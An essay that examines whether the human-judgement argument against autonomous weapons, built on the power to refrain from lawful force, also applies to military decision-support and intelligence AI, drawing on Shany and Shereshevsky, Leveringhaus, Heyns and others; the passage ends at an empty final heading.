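# Does the human-judgement argument against autonomous weapons extend to military decision-support and intelligence AI?

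## Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the laws of war

Autonomous weapons can find a target and fire at it without a person triggering the attack. Military decision-support software sorts surveillance data, flags buildings or people as possible targets and gives recommendations to an officer, who decides. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. One objection, the human-judgement argument, is that these weapons are objectionable even if they comply perfectly with the laws of war, because only a person can decline to use force that the law permits.

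The dispute over whether the human-judgement argument also covers decision-support and intelligence software is newer than the one over autonomous weapons, and probably more pressing in practice. The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) judge in *Programmed to Obey* that full-fledged autonomous weapons largely remain in the future, while several militaries already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons nevertheless leave such software off their formal agenda. Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that it is left out because, in theory, a person still makes the targeting decision.

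### What the law asks of an attacker

The laws of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law, govern how the parties to an armed conflict may use force. They bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. Three of these laws apply to nearly every decision to attack.

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target only combatants and other fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives, according to the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

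Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects harm to civilians or their property that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. According to *Proportionality in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), the rule is customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or giving a warning. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

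Suppose an army learns of an ammunition store in the basement of an apartment block. The store is a military objective and the families upstairs are civilians, so the army may target the store but not the families. It must estimate how many residents a strike would kill and judge whether destroying the ammunition justifies those deaths. It must also check that the ammunition is really there, and consider using a smaller bomb or striking when most of the residents are out. An attack that kills some residents can still be lawful, but according to an expert report from the ICRC, only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the civilian harm to be excessive.

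The law doesn't define "excessive" or "feasible" numerically. A commander has to judge what is excessive or feasible in each case, which is one reason people doubt that a machine could.

### Weapons that fire and software that advises

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Shany and Shereshevsky's standard example is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies targets with an algorithm and fires a missile at them. People design the drone and choose where to send it, but they play no part after that. Autonomous weapons need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mention that some classifications include landmines. Governments are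 mainly concerned with machine learning that would let a weapon work in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons have no universally accepted definition and that most specialists treat autonomy as a matter of degree. It finds that the most frequently cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons.

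Much of the debate uses the term "the loop", meaning the sequence from finding a target to firing at it. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person tells it to. A weapon with a human on the loop will fire by itself, but a person is watching and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is running.

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes those with a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it, so long as the weapon can select and engage targets without further input. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the wording. Shany and Shereshevsky object to weapons without "meaningful human control". The phrase has no settled meaning, and they take it narrowly to mean that a person, in or on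 the loop, must be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging its target. Broader readings would count the people who designed the weapon or ordered its deployment. So a missile battery under live supervision can be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition and still fall outside Shany and Shereshevsky's objection. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group has moved away from "meaningful human control" and now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

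A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses data and offers targets, assessments or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun group what these systems do into describing (for instance, filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones), predicting (for instance, where enemy troops will move) and recommending (for instance, a target or an optimal course of action). A system may do some or all of these.

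Intelligence-analysis AI is the part of decision support furthest from the strike. It sorts, fuses or interprets collected data before anyone has proposed a target. Hepworth and colleagues describe a system that merges many sensor feeds into a single picture of the situation for commanders. The system makes no recommendations, but it still influences what commanders think and so, perhaps, what they decide. Hepworth and colleagues note that the same is true of all information a person assesses.

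### From data to strike

Armed forces divide up targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They suspect that AI support for setting goals is still more aspiration than reality. The software works in the later phases, which break down into eight steps for the ammunition store.

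1. Collecting data. Drones film the street, satellites photograph the block, and listening posts pick up telephone and radio traffic.
2. Analysing the data. Analysts look for signs of a military presence, such as lorries that unload at night. Intelligence-analysis AI belongs here. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, began as an effort to analyse large volumes of drone video with machine learning.
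3. Nominating a target. Somebody proposes the building as a target and gives it a place on a list. At this step a decision-support system can do the proposing or the ranking. The Maven Smart System, an interface that presents the results of Maven's analysis, highlights potential targets for its users, in Nadibaidze's account.
4. Estimating civilian harm. Planners work out who lives in the block and what a particular bomb would do to it and to its neighbours. Some commentators think that AI could improve these estimates, for example by mapping critical infrastructure. Blanchard and Bruun also cite an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition.
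5. Legal review. A military lawyer checks the plan against distinction, proportionality and precautions. (States also review new weapons before they adopt them, which is a separate exercise.)
6. Approval. A commander with the authority to do so accepts the plan, rejects it or asks for more information. Decision support, by definition, stops short of this act.
7. The strike. Autonomous weapons do their work here. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has an "auto-fire" mode in which it engages a selected target independently of its operator.
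8. Assessment. Analysts establish what the strike hit and whether to repeat it. Decision-support systems can help them to judge the damage.

In real operations, the steps on the list repeat, run in both directions and sometimes happen at once. But the list shows a difference between the two technologies that is more basic than who fires the weapon. With decision support, the commander at step 6 approves an attack on a specific building. With the loitering drone, the commander approves a type of target, perhaps within a certain area and for a certain number of hours, and the drone determines afterwards which particular vehicle or person fits the description. In Blanchard and Bruun's terms, an autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance, whereas the user of a decision-support system makes the particular one.

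The same equipment can count as an autonomous weapon or as decision support. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects a target but leaves the engagement to the operator, so it looks much like a decision-support system connected to a missile. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the label often has to depend on how the system is used: how a unit has configured it, what the unit's rules of engagement are, and whether the software is connected to a weapon.

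The word "support" also doesn't settle how much the software contributes. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute that these systems are harmless aids. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which are core functions of targeting, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their argument concerns how people reportedly use the software and doesn't change the definition, which still requires the person at step 6 to say yes.

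### Two objections to military AI

Critics of military AI make two complaints that are easily confused. Heyns (2017), a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, separated them by asking two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

"Can they do it?" concerns whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law. A machine may fail to tell a fighter from a civilian, or have no sensible way to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun list familiar technical concerns: systems too opaque for anyone to foresee their failures, poor battlefield data, deliberate tampering by the enemy, and models that fail outside the conditions they were built for.

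This objection extends easily to decision support, because false information about a target is dangerous in either case, but the harm occurs differently. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter attacks the farmer, whereas software that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ too. A drone can have limits on target types, area and duration, or a switch to shut it off, while software needs users who are able to challenge its output. Human control offers only partial protection, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

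Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Shany and Shereshevsky take no side on whether that will happen. They accept for the sake of argument that the weapons may follow the rules as well as people or better, but they still object because, they argue, something of value is lost when no human being can hold back. This objection would apply even if better sensors and cleaner data eliminated every mistake.

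The objection at issue here is the one that applies even when a weapon obeys the law perfectly, and it is much less obvious that it extends beyond weapons. In the ammunition store example, software has found the store, ranked it above other sites and recommended a bomb. Even if the software is right about everything, and distinction, proportionality and precautions all permit the strike, an officer with the file on her screen can still turn it down. Does an objection to losing the power to refuse apply to this software, or only to weapons that leave nobody able to refuse?

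## The argument from the choice not to use lawful force

The best-known illustration of the power to refuse comes from the Spanish Civil War. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) recalls going out before dawn to snipe at the Fascist trenches outside Huesca. He and another man were still in a ditch about a hundred yards from the enemy line when daylight came. Aeroplanes from their own side flew over, and a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell took him for a messenger but didn't shoot. He writes that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature".

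The runner had no legal protection, whatever the state of his clothes, because he was an enemy soldier who was neither surrendering nor too badly hurt to fight.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) along with four others, and writers on war call the five stories the naked soldiers. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German taking a bath, and he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the same war, took aim at an Austrian officer, watched him light a cigarette and decided not to fire. Walzer says that killing these men would have broken no rule, but the refusals still seem to him to go to the heart of the moral conventions of war. He thinks that the five soldiers recognised the enemy as a fellow creature whose person was as valuable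 as their own, which is what it means to grant that somebody has a right to life. He likens their refusals to supererogation, or going beyond the call of duty, except that these soldiers did less than the rules permitted.

The stories are weak evidence about how soldiers behave. Orwell admits that he was a poor shot and that he was thinking chiefly about getting back to his own trench while the enemy watched the aeroplanes. (Walzer's quotation leaves out the second admission.) Orwell thought the incident demonstrated "Nothing very much", because that kind of thing happens all the time in all wars. Graves passed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the bather. These cases show that a person with a lawful target in his sights can decide against using the force that the law permits, but not that human soldiers save large numbers of lives by holding back. Several philosophers and lawyers have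 argued that autonomous weapons take away this choice to refrain.

### The ability to do otherwise

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus made the case in *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016). He regards autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made, so a person still decides to kill. He objects that a soldier who has decided to shoot can change his mind until he pulls the trigger, whereas once a programmer has sent out an unsupervised weapon, neither the programmer nor the weapon can reconsider. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Leveringhaus writes that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise", which he considers a central component of human agency.

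He wants to keep that agency at the point where somebody delivers the force, whether by pulling a trigger, throwing a grenade or pushing a button. So physical distance from the target is not a problem in itself, since the operator of a remotely piloted drone can still decline to push the button.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, is cautious about how much this proves. He was responding to UN secretary-general António Guterres, who had called autonomous weapons morally repugnant. Leveringhaus reviews three objections to the weapons, including his own, and finds that none justifies that description. He concludes that the weapons are a moral problem at present because their behaviour is too hard to predict.

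The lawyer's version of the argument is about as old as the diplomatic debate. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, developed ideas that he had put to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He observes that soldiers sometimes think "it's lawful, but it's awful" and hold back, even when they are legally, and perhaps ethically, entitled to use force. If armies can set autonomous weapons to use force to the full extent of the law, Heyns argues, people will die whom a human attacker would have spared. He also thinks that facing a machine reduces a person to an object that has to be destroyed, because the person cannot appeal, even in vain, to the enemy's humanity.

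The claim about lives is a prediction that could turn out to be false, because a machine that never spared anyone out of pity might still kill fewer people overall if it made far fewer mistakes. The claim about the target doesn't depend on how many people are killed. Heyns limited his objection to machines without meaningful human control. He thought that machines under such control do not violate the rights to life and dignity, and he saw no special reason to ban them.

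### Choice, whatever the motive

Arguments from compassion have an obvious weakness. Soldiers feel anger, fear and cruelty as well as pity, and a man who spares a half-dressed messenger might later burn down a village. Anyone who credits human soldiers with mercy must also take their massacres into account.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that people who rely on compassion have to answer this. They share the concerns of Leveringhaus and Heyns and see some merit in the appeal to compassion, but they base their own case on the loss of choice itself. In their 2025 summary of the argument for an Oxford University blog, a soldier may hold back out of compassion, instinct, confusion or a whim. He may also do so for a political reason, such as limiting the carnage to make peace easier, or for no apparent reason.

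On this view, Orwell's mixed motives don't weaken the argument. He could have fired and he didn't, and it doesn't matter whether his reason was the trousers, the aeroplanes or his own bad aim. The argument doesn't require soldiers to be kind, or even more kind than cruel on average.

Most people admire mercy, but it is less clear why anyone should value the bare possibility that a soldier will act on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky give two answers, one about human dignity and one about the structure of the laws of war. Somebody could accept either without the other.

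### The dignity argument

Shany and Shereshevsky draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life, someone who controls his destiny to some degree through successive decisions. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. A life with dignity involves being, in part, the author of one's own life, and believing that one's fate is not entirely settled from outside.
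2. In combat, an attacker keeps some of this authorship only if he can decline to use lawful force, and a target can hope to survive the encounter only if the attacker is able to decline.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is operating without meaningful human control, no person can decline. Neither the people who deployed it nor the people it attacks can reasonably believe that a different outcome is still possible.
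4. Therefore such a weapon wrongs both attacker and target, even if it kills only people whom the law allows it to kill.

The dignity in premise 1 depends on belief as well as on actual power. For Shany and Shereshevsky, living with dignity partly means perceiving that nobody's life story is written in advance, because everyone involved has agency. They cite the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who argued that people need to believe in free will whether or not it exists, so they don't have to settle whether it does. Relying on belief also makes the wrong to the target depend partly on what he believes about his attacker, and a soldier under fire may not know whether a person or a program is aiming at him.

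Premise 3 has to mean that if a tank crew survives, nobody will have chosen to spare it. It can't mean that the crew's fate is known in advance, although Shany and Shereshevsky's description of a battlefield of autonomous weapons as predetermined, scripted and mechanical suggests that. Leveringhaus notes that autonomous systems are less predictable than merely automated ones, and that an army that sends out a weapon to hunt enemy tanks would find it hard to say when and where it will attack, or which tank. A given crew might well get away.

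But the people who programmed the weapon and sent it out had a choice too. Shany and Shereshevsky raise this difficulty themselves, against two older arguments from dignity. One, found in the literature surveyed by Sharkey (2018), is that a machine cannot understand or value the life it takes. The other comes from Peter Asaro, who published an early case for a ban in 2012 and holds that any system of justice for human beings must rely on human reason, and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

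Shany and Shereshevsky reply that both arguments presuppose a clear line between killing with human control and killing without it. If programmers set up a drone to carry out lawful attacks on legitimate targets, it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier on the battlefield, who may simply be firing at coordinates from a distant command centre that may itself be using decision-support AI. Their own argument is that the difference lies in timing. The programmers exercised human reason before the encounter, and nobody could reconsider once the weapon was on its way.

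Asaro's claim and Shany and Shereshevsky's dignity argument can also lead to different conclusions about the same strike. Suppose an officer accepts, without thinking about it, a machine's finding that a building is a lawful target, but knows she can call off the attack at any time. Anyone who agrees with Asaro ought to be troubled, because human reasoning contributed almost nothing to the judgement that the attack was justified. But the dignity argument gives no reason to object, because she was free to refrain throughout.

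### The permission argument

The other argument starts from the law and has nothing to do with anybody's life story:

1. The laws of war permit force against lawful targets. Generally speaking, they don't require it.
2. This freedom has a purpose. It leaves room for humanity in war and helps to stop even a lawful war from becoming a total one.
3. An autonomous weapon that complies with the law would attack every lawful target that it identifies.
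4. Therefore such a weapon turns a permission into an instruction, and defeats the purpose of the laws of war without breaking any of them.

To explain what would be lost, Shany and Shereshevsky use the image of a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the total amount of harm that the laws of war authorise. The floor is the harm that armies actually do under that authority, and in practice it may be a good deal lower. ("Floor" is a slightly confusing word for it, since the law sets no minimum.)

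Suppose an army finds a hundred lawful targets in a month and strikes sixty of them. Measured by the number of strikes, the gap between the harm the law allows and the harm the army does is forty attacks. Now suppose the army hands the same hundred targets to autonomous weapons with perfect legal judgement, and they strike them all. That closes the gap. Every strike is lawful, but the war is much more destructive. Shany and Shereshevsky believe that this gap is essential to the humane purpose that the drafters of the laws of war had in mind, and that scholars have paid it too little attention.

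The laws of war permit force without requiring it, a point Shany and Shereshevsky call uncontested. In 2009 the ICRC tried to narrow this permission. It published guidance that derived, from the principles of humanity and military necessity, a duty to use the least harmful means even against people who are lawful targets. Under that duty, an army that could easily capture an enemy soldier swimming naked in a river would have to capture him rather than kill him. Key states and commentators largely rejected the idea, so the soldier's life still depends on what his enemies choose to do.

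Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice not to use lawful force with both the soldier and others in the chain of command, and they may disagree. Lussu believed that it was his duty to fire at the Austrian. If he had such a duty, it came from his army, because no law of war imposed it. One army could in principle order its soldiers to attack every lawful target, and another could tell them to leave half alone. The law would still permit attacks on all of those targets in both cases, but the individual soldier might have little say in whether to attack.

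The claim that the permission has a humanitarian purpose is easier to dispute than the permission itself. Shany and Shereshevsky infer the purpose from the structure of the rules, which treat violence as a compromise that war makes necessary and so never encourage an army to attack everything it may. A sceptic could accept that the law contains no duty to attack but think that this is just how prohibitions work. Traffic law also permits driving at the speed limit without requiring it, and few people would say that a car that always drove at the limit had defeated the law's purpose. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since driving at the limit doesn't kill the people the law exists to protect. But it shows that premise 2 depends on a view about what the laws of war are for, because the word "may" alone doesn't establish their purpose.

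Premise 3, that a law-abiding weapon would attack everything it lawfully could, is a prediction about how armies will program their weapons. It does not follow from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

### A law-abiding machine and two caveats

In the dignity argument, the assumption that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as people do only sets other objections aside. The assumption matters more in the permission argument, because a weapon that attacks everything the law permits, and nothing else, would raise the harm done to the level the law allows.

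Leveringhaus works with a similar assumption but doubts that it describes any real machine. He finds it hard to see how a machine could ever make the qualitative judgement that a particular person is a combatant. He also suspects that armed forces may have little interest in weapons that hunt individual people, and may prefer ones that attack tanks, missiles or submarines, which are easier to identify. If he is right, the dignity argument will barely apply to some of the weapons actually built, such as systems that intercept missiles, because a missile has no hopes to disappoint. The argument can still apply to weapons that attack tanks or submarines, since these usually have crews.

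One of Shany and Shereshevsky's two caveats is that a large enough humanitarian gain could outweigh their argument. They see the laws of war as pragmatic rules for reducing suffering once war has broken out. On those terms, there would be a strong case for accepting a weapon that dramatically reduced civilian deaths, whatever its effect on anyone's sense of authorship. They therefore don't defend an absolute ban. They refer to threshold deontology, the view that a moral constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough, and say their arguments increase the benefit needed to justify autonomous weapons by their results.

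Shany and Shereshevsky don't say how much an autonomous weapon must improve compliance with the law to compensate for the loss of human choice. Two people could accept every premise and still disagree about a weapon that halved the number of civilian deaths. In practice, the argument moves the burden of proof to the state, which would have to make a strong case that the improvement would be large enough before using such a weapon. They suggest that the natural place to make that case is the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

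The other caveat is that if engineers could build an autonomous weapon that imitated human restraint by sometimes sparing lawful targets, the harm done would again fall below the harm the law allows, and the permission argument would lose force. Shany and Shereshevsky are less sure how this would affect the dignity argument, because the mercy would itself be programmed. They see few signs that any state has concrete plans for such a weapon. They also warn that a weapon that copied human behaviour might copy fear, revenge and hatred along with restraint.

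Sparing lawful targets may be easier than they suggest, because an army doesn't need to simulate a human being to do it. It could instruct the drone to attack only tanks, or to leave retreating troops alone, and many people whom the law allows it to kill would survive. Such instructions would be enough to restore a gap between the force the law permits and the force the drone uses. They would not answer the dignity argument, since a retreating soldier would be spared only because of a mission setting, and no one could decide to spare the soldier next to him who had not yet turned back.

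Neither argument describes a rule already in force. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule in the laws of war that explicitly demands human control. They find some support in the principle of humanity, which is used to fill gaps in the law under the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old. They find more in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which both Heyns and Shany had been members, took the view in its General Comment 36 of 2019 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use respects the right to life. The comment covers compassion, judgement and legal responsibility, and Shany and Shereshevsky add the emphasis on choice. They would prefer states to write new rules specifically for these weapons.

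### Where weapons enter the argument

The dignity argument's premise that a dignified life involves some authorship is about human life in general. The premise about attacker and target concerns only the power to decline to use lawful force, not what might remove it. Autonomous weapons appear only in premise 3, as one thing that removes that power.

The permission argument has the same structure. Its premises about what the law permits, and why, would be just as true in a world without computers. Its only claim about autonomous weapons is the prediction that they would attack every lawful target.

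In each argument, the part about weapons is a factual claim that another fact of the same kind could replace. Human soldiers under strict orders to hit every lawful target would do as much harm as the law allows, without any AI. If they had no way to disobey, the dignity argument would apply to them too. Leveringhaus's version is harder to extend to decision-support software, because he is concerned with human agency at the point where force is delivered, and the software is used before then.

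The dignity argument applies when nobody is able to decline a strike, while the permission argument gets stronger as the army spares fewer lawful targets. If the army in the example went from sparing forty lawful targets to sparing ten, it would have lost most of its restraint beyond what the law requires, even if an officer had been free to refuse every strike. Shany and Shereshevsky deny that their case carries over directly to decision support, because a person can still reject the recommendation. That reply addresses the premise about the power to decline, but it doesn't by itself establish how many lawful targets an army with such software would go on sparing.

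## First view: the argument stops where a person can still refuse

Suppose the software that found the ammunition store also identifies the enemy soldier who drives lorries to it. He is a combatant, alone on an empty road, and the software recommends a strike. The officer can still let him drive on, so Shany and Shereshevsky would not apply their argument against autonomous weapons to this case. They write that their claims "do not directly translate" to other military AI if a person can choose whether to follow the machine.

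Much of the writing on decision support warns that human approval is nominal, because the software works fast, officers are busy and people tend to trust automated output. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of an intelligence tool that tells a commander the exact location of a weapons cache in a residential building and reports with certainty that no civilians are there. A commander in the middle of heavy fighting may be unlikely to question that report. Shany and Shereshevsky call the assumption of heavy deference "questionable", and researchers are still measuring how far people defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for instance, compares future American officers with the general public. Shany and Shereshevsky still accept the assumption for the sake of argument, and they also suppose that the software applies the laws of war at least as well as people do.

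These assumptions leave the narrow question of whether an officer who nearly always follows an excellent machine's recommendations has lost the power to refrain. Shany and Shereshevsky set aside whether real systems are accurate, although they think the legality of such systems depends mostly on accuracy. They also don't defend decision support in general. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2026 episode of the Software Engineering Daily podcast, Shany doubted that officers in intense combat could effectively oversee these systems, and complained that armies had started using them without a good legal framework. Someone can therefore hold this first view and still want strict rules for targeting software on other grounds.

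### Trusting a machine about the law

An officer deciding whether to attack the driver has to settle whether the law permits the attack and whether to carry it out. Shany and Shereshevsky think it reasonable to assume that officers defer to software because they believe it is better than people at telling whether a target is lawful. An officer who defers for that reason hands over only the legal question, and she still decides whether to spare a man she may lawfully kill.

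Lussu, the Italian lieutenant who watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette, had no doubt that the man was an enemy. A machine that confirmed this with perfect accuracy would have given him no new reason to fire.

In the Software Engineering Daily interview, Shany adds some practical reasons for sparing a target even after it has been found lawful. A soldier may think the enemy in front of him poses no real threat. An army may want to avoid escalating the conflict, or may spare the other side's political leaders so that its own are spared in return.

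*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is about how soldiers can responsibly use software whose workings they can't inspect, but it makes a similar distinction. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants as legitimate targets and still miss morally important facts about whether to attack them. They think nobody could train a system on every factor that might influence a decision to kill.

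Shany and Shereshevsky add that deferring is itself a choice. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best has made a decision about her own treatment, and she can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. Similarly, an officer who decides to rely on the software has used her agency.

This view rests largely on a comparison with human advisers. Shany and Shereshevsky note that commanders may rely too heavily on their intelligence officers as well as on AI. Commanders have always acted on reports they couldn't check, and many pilots have bombed coordinates that someone else worked out. If relying on another's assessment were enough to destroy agency, the objection would apply to every army with an intelligence staff. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain how it affects an officer's agency in a way that a trusted human adviser does not.

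### Choice under pressure

Their other reason concerns how much freedom a choice needs. Shany and Shereshevsky say that they are interested in the formal ability to choose, meaning the bare power to reject a recommendation, whatever pressures bear on the person who holds it. They support this with an analogy from criminal law:

1. Soldiers act under severe social and psychological pressure, which sometimes includes pressure from their comrades to break the law.
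2. Courts nevertheless hold them criminally responsible for what they do, which presupposes that they had enough agency to act differently.
3. An officer who feels compelled to accept a machine's recommendation is also under pressure, and she too keeps the power to override it.
4. So she has enough agency for the purposes of the dignity argument.

Likewise, they claim that the target, the driver, hasn't lost all hope, because somebody could still decide to spare him. A prisoner on death row is in a similar position if the governor could commute his sentence but has never used that power. His chances look terrible, but his death isn't settled until the governor declines to act. In their 2025 summary for the Oxford blog, Shany and Shereshevsky go a little further and suggest that even "constrained choices" could satisfy their concern for dignity, including choices that fall short of the emerging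 international standards of meaningful human control.

The statute of the International Criminal Court can excuse a person who commits a crime because of a threat of imminent death or serious injury, so the power to refuse is not always enough for criminal responsibility. This exception helps Shany and Shereshevsky's argument more than it weakens it, because a recommendation on a screen is not a comparable threat, even at the end of a long shift with more recommendations waiting.

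Knowledge is a harder problem for the analogy. In the podcast interview, Shany says that a war crime conviction requires intent, meaning roughly that the accused knew the likely result. Someone who doesn't understand how an AI system works is unlikely to meet that test. His example is an American strike that hit a school early in the 2026 war with Iran. Some people speculated that an AI system had relied on old maps that showed the building as part of a military base. Shany stresses that nobody knows whether AI was involved, but says that if this were what happened, probably no one would be legally to blame. On the face of it, this undercuts the analogy, because if courts can't hold the users of these systems responsible, the responsibility of soldiers can't show that the users have agency.

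I think a defender would say the analogy survives because the officer in that story would escape conviction because of what she didn't know. She could have refused the strike but had no idea there was a reason to. The human-judgement argument is also about strikes on lawful targets, where there is no crime to prosecute. But the example does add a condition to formal choice. The officer has to know at least that a strike on somebody will follow and that she can stop it. If she clicks "approve" on a numbered entry without realising that it stands for a man in a lorry, she hasn't chosen to kill him in the sense that a criminal court would look for.

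The analogy also leaves open whether the agency needed for blame is enough. A court only requires that a person had enough freedom to be punished fairly. The case for effective choice is that someone who wants restraint to survive in practice may also ask that the person have time, information and protection from reprisal.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

A separate argument for the importance of people comes from economics and does not depend on dignity. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that greater military reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important. They set out the reasoning at length in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action.

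Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information available. It includes both recognising a face in a photograph and forecasting where a convoy will be tomorrow. Judgement means working out what is valuable, which economists call specifying the payoffs. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for the goods people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction, and somebody has to decide what each prediction is worth, so demand for judgement should rise.

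Software might estimate a 95 per cent chance that the lorry driver is an enemy soldier and a 10 per cent chance that an attack on him would also kill a passing cyclist. Those percentages don't determine how bad the cyclist's death would be or whether killing one driver is worth anything. An army that produces ten times as many estimates has to answer these questions ten times as often. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, they expect people and machines to work together.

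If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, targeting software still leaves people to decide whether to spare somebody, because that decision is a matter of values. The first view would then rest on what the technology does as well as on the officer's formal power to refuse. I would not put much weight on this argument, and perhaps they would not either, for reasons that appear in their own work.

Greater demand for judgement doesn't guarantee a supply of it, so an army may badly need officers who weigh each strike and not have them. According to the summary of the 2022 article, good data and clear judgement may be missing in war, or less present than in business. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to build more formal procedures around it. He lists unmanageable administrative complexity and unappreciated human suffering among the unintended results.

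People can also sometimes make a judgement in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one judgement can cover many cases if someone can define precisely when to act, which tempts organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. A general might decide once that a missile strike is justified against any driver identified with 95 per cent confidence. All the values then come from a human being, as the theory requires, but the officer at the screen has nothing left to weigh. The general, like the programmer of the autonomous drone, decides before anyone has seen the driver, so the two cases differ only in that the officer can still refuse.

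Newer software also makes the line between prediction and judgement harder to draw. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models, which can plan and carry out a series of steps. Designers of older systems had to fix in advance what the software should look for. With a language-model agent, a commander could type that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent would work out what to look for, direct sensors to collect more data and decide when it had enough. Davidovic argues that this makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the process the agent handles, though she says it is unclear how far armies have got with such uses.

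*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a language model's "judgment" is only a prediction of text, with no values or commitments behind it. Even if this is true, it does not defend Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction against Davidovic's worry, because an army can use predicted text where an analyst used to exercise judgement. The commander in her example keeps the final decision about the truck, but he may never learn which facts the agent filtered out as unimportant, including one that would have led him to hold fire.

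### When "lawful" and "recommended" arrive together

The argument about deference depends on officers being able to tell a finding about the law apart from advice to attack. That may depend on what the screen shows them. One version might give the driver's legal status and the evidence for it, and leave the decision blank. Another might rank him third on tonight's list and mark him "recommended", a label that combines his legal status, his military value and the expected harm to civilians. An officer who trusts the first screen accepts that he is a lawful target, while one who trusts the second also accepts that he should be attacked.

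Shany's own description of current systems is closer to the combined screen. He says in the Software Engineering Daily interview that they recommend which targets to engage, what weapons to use and how to assess harm to civilians. There is also some reason to think presentation matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites psychological research on how the framing of information changes decisions, and warns that poor interface design and inadequate training can lead operators to defer uncritically to output they don't understand. This doesn't show that a combined label makes officers less merciful, but it does make it unsafe to assume that they defer to the system only about the law.

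Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that an officer who follows a "recommended" label has chosen to follow it. But a commander who launches an autonomous drone has also chosen to rely on a machine, and they don't think his choice is enough. Unlike the commander, the officer can still reconsider this particular driver before the missile leaves, but that is again the formal power to refuse. Once the two outputs merge, the argument about deference adds little, and the view depends almost entirely on whether that formal power is enough.

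A better reply would be that the combined label is a design fault. An army could require software to report legal status separately and leave the officer to record her own decision. This fits Shany and Shereshevsky's conditional conclusion, which applies to systems that leave people able to choose. How far the argument reaches would then depend on the design of each interface.

### A weapon with a veto

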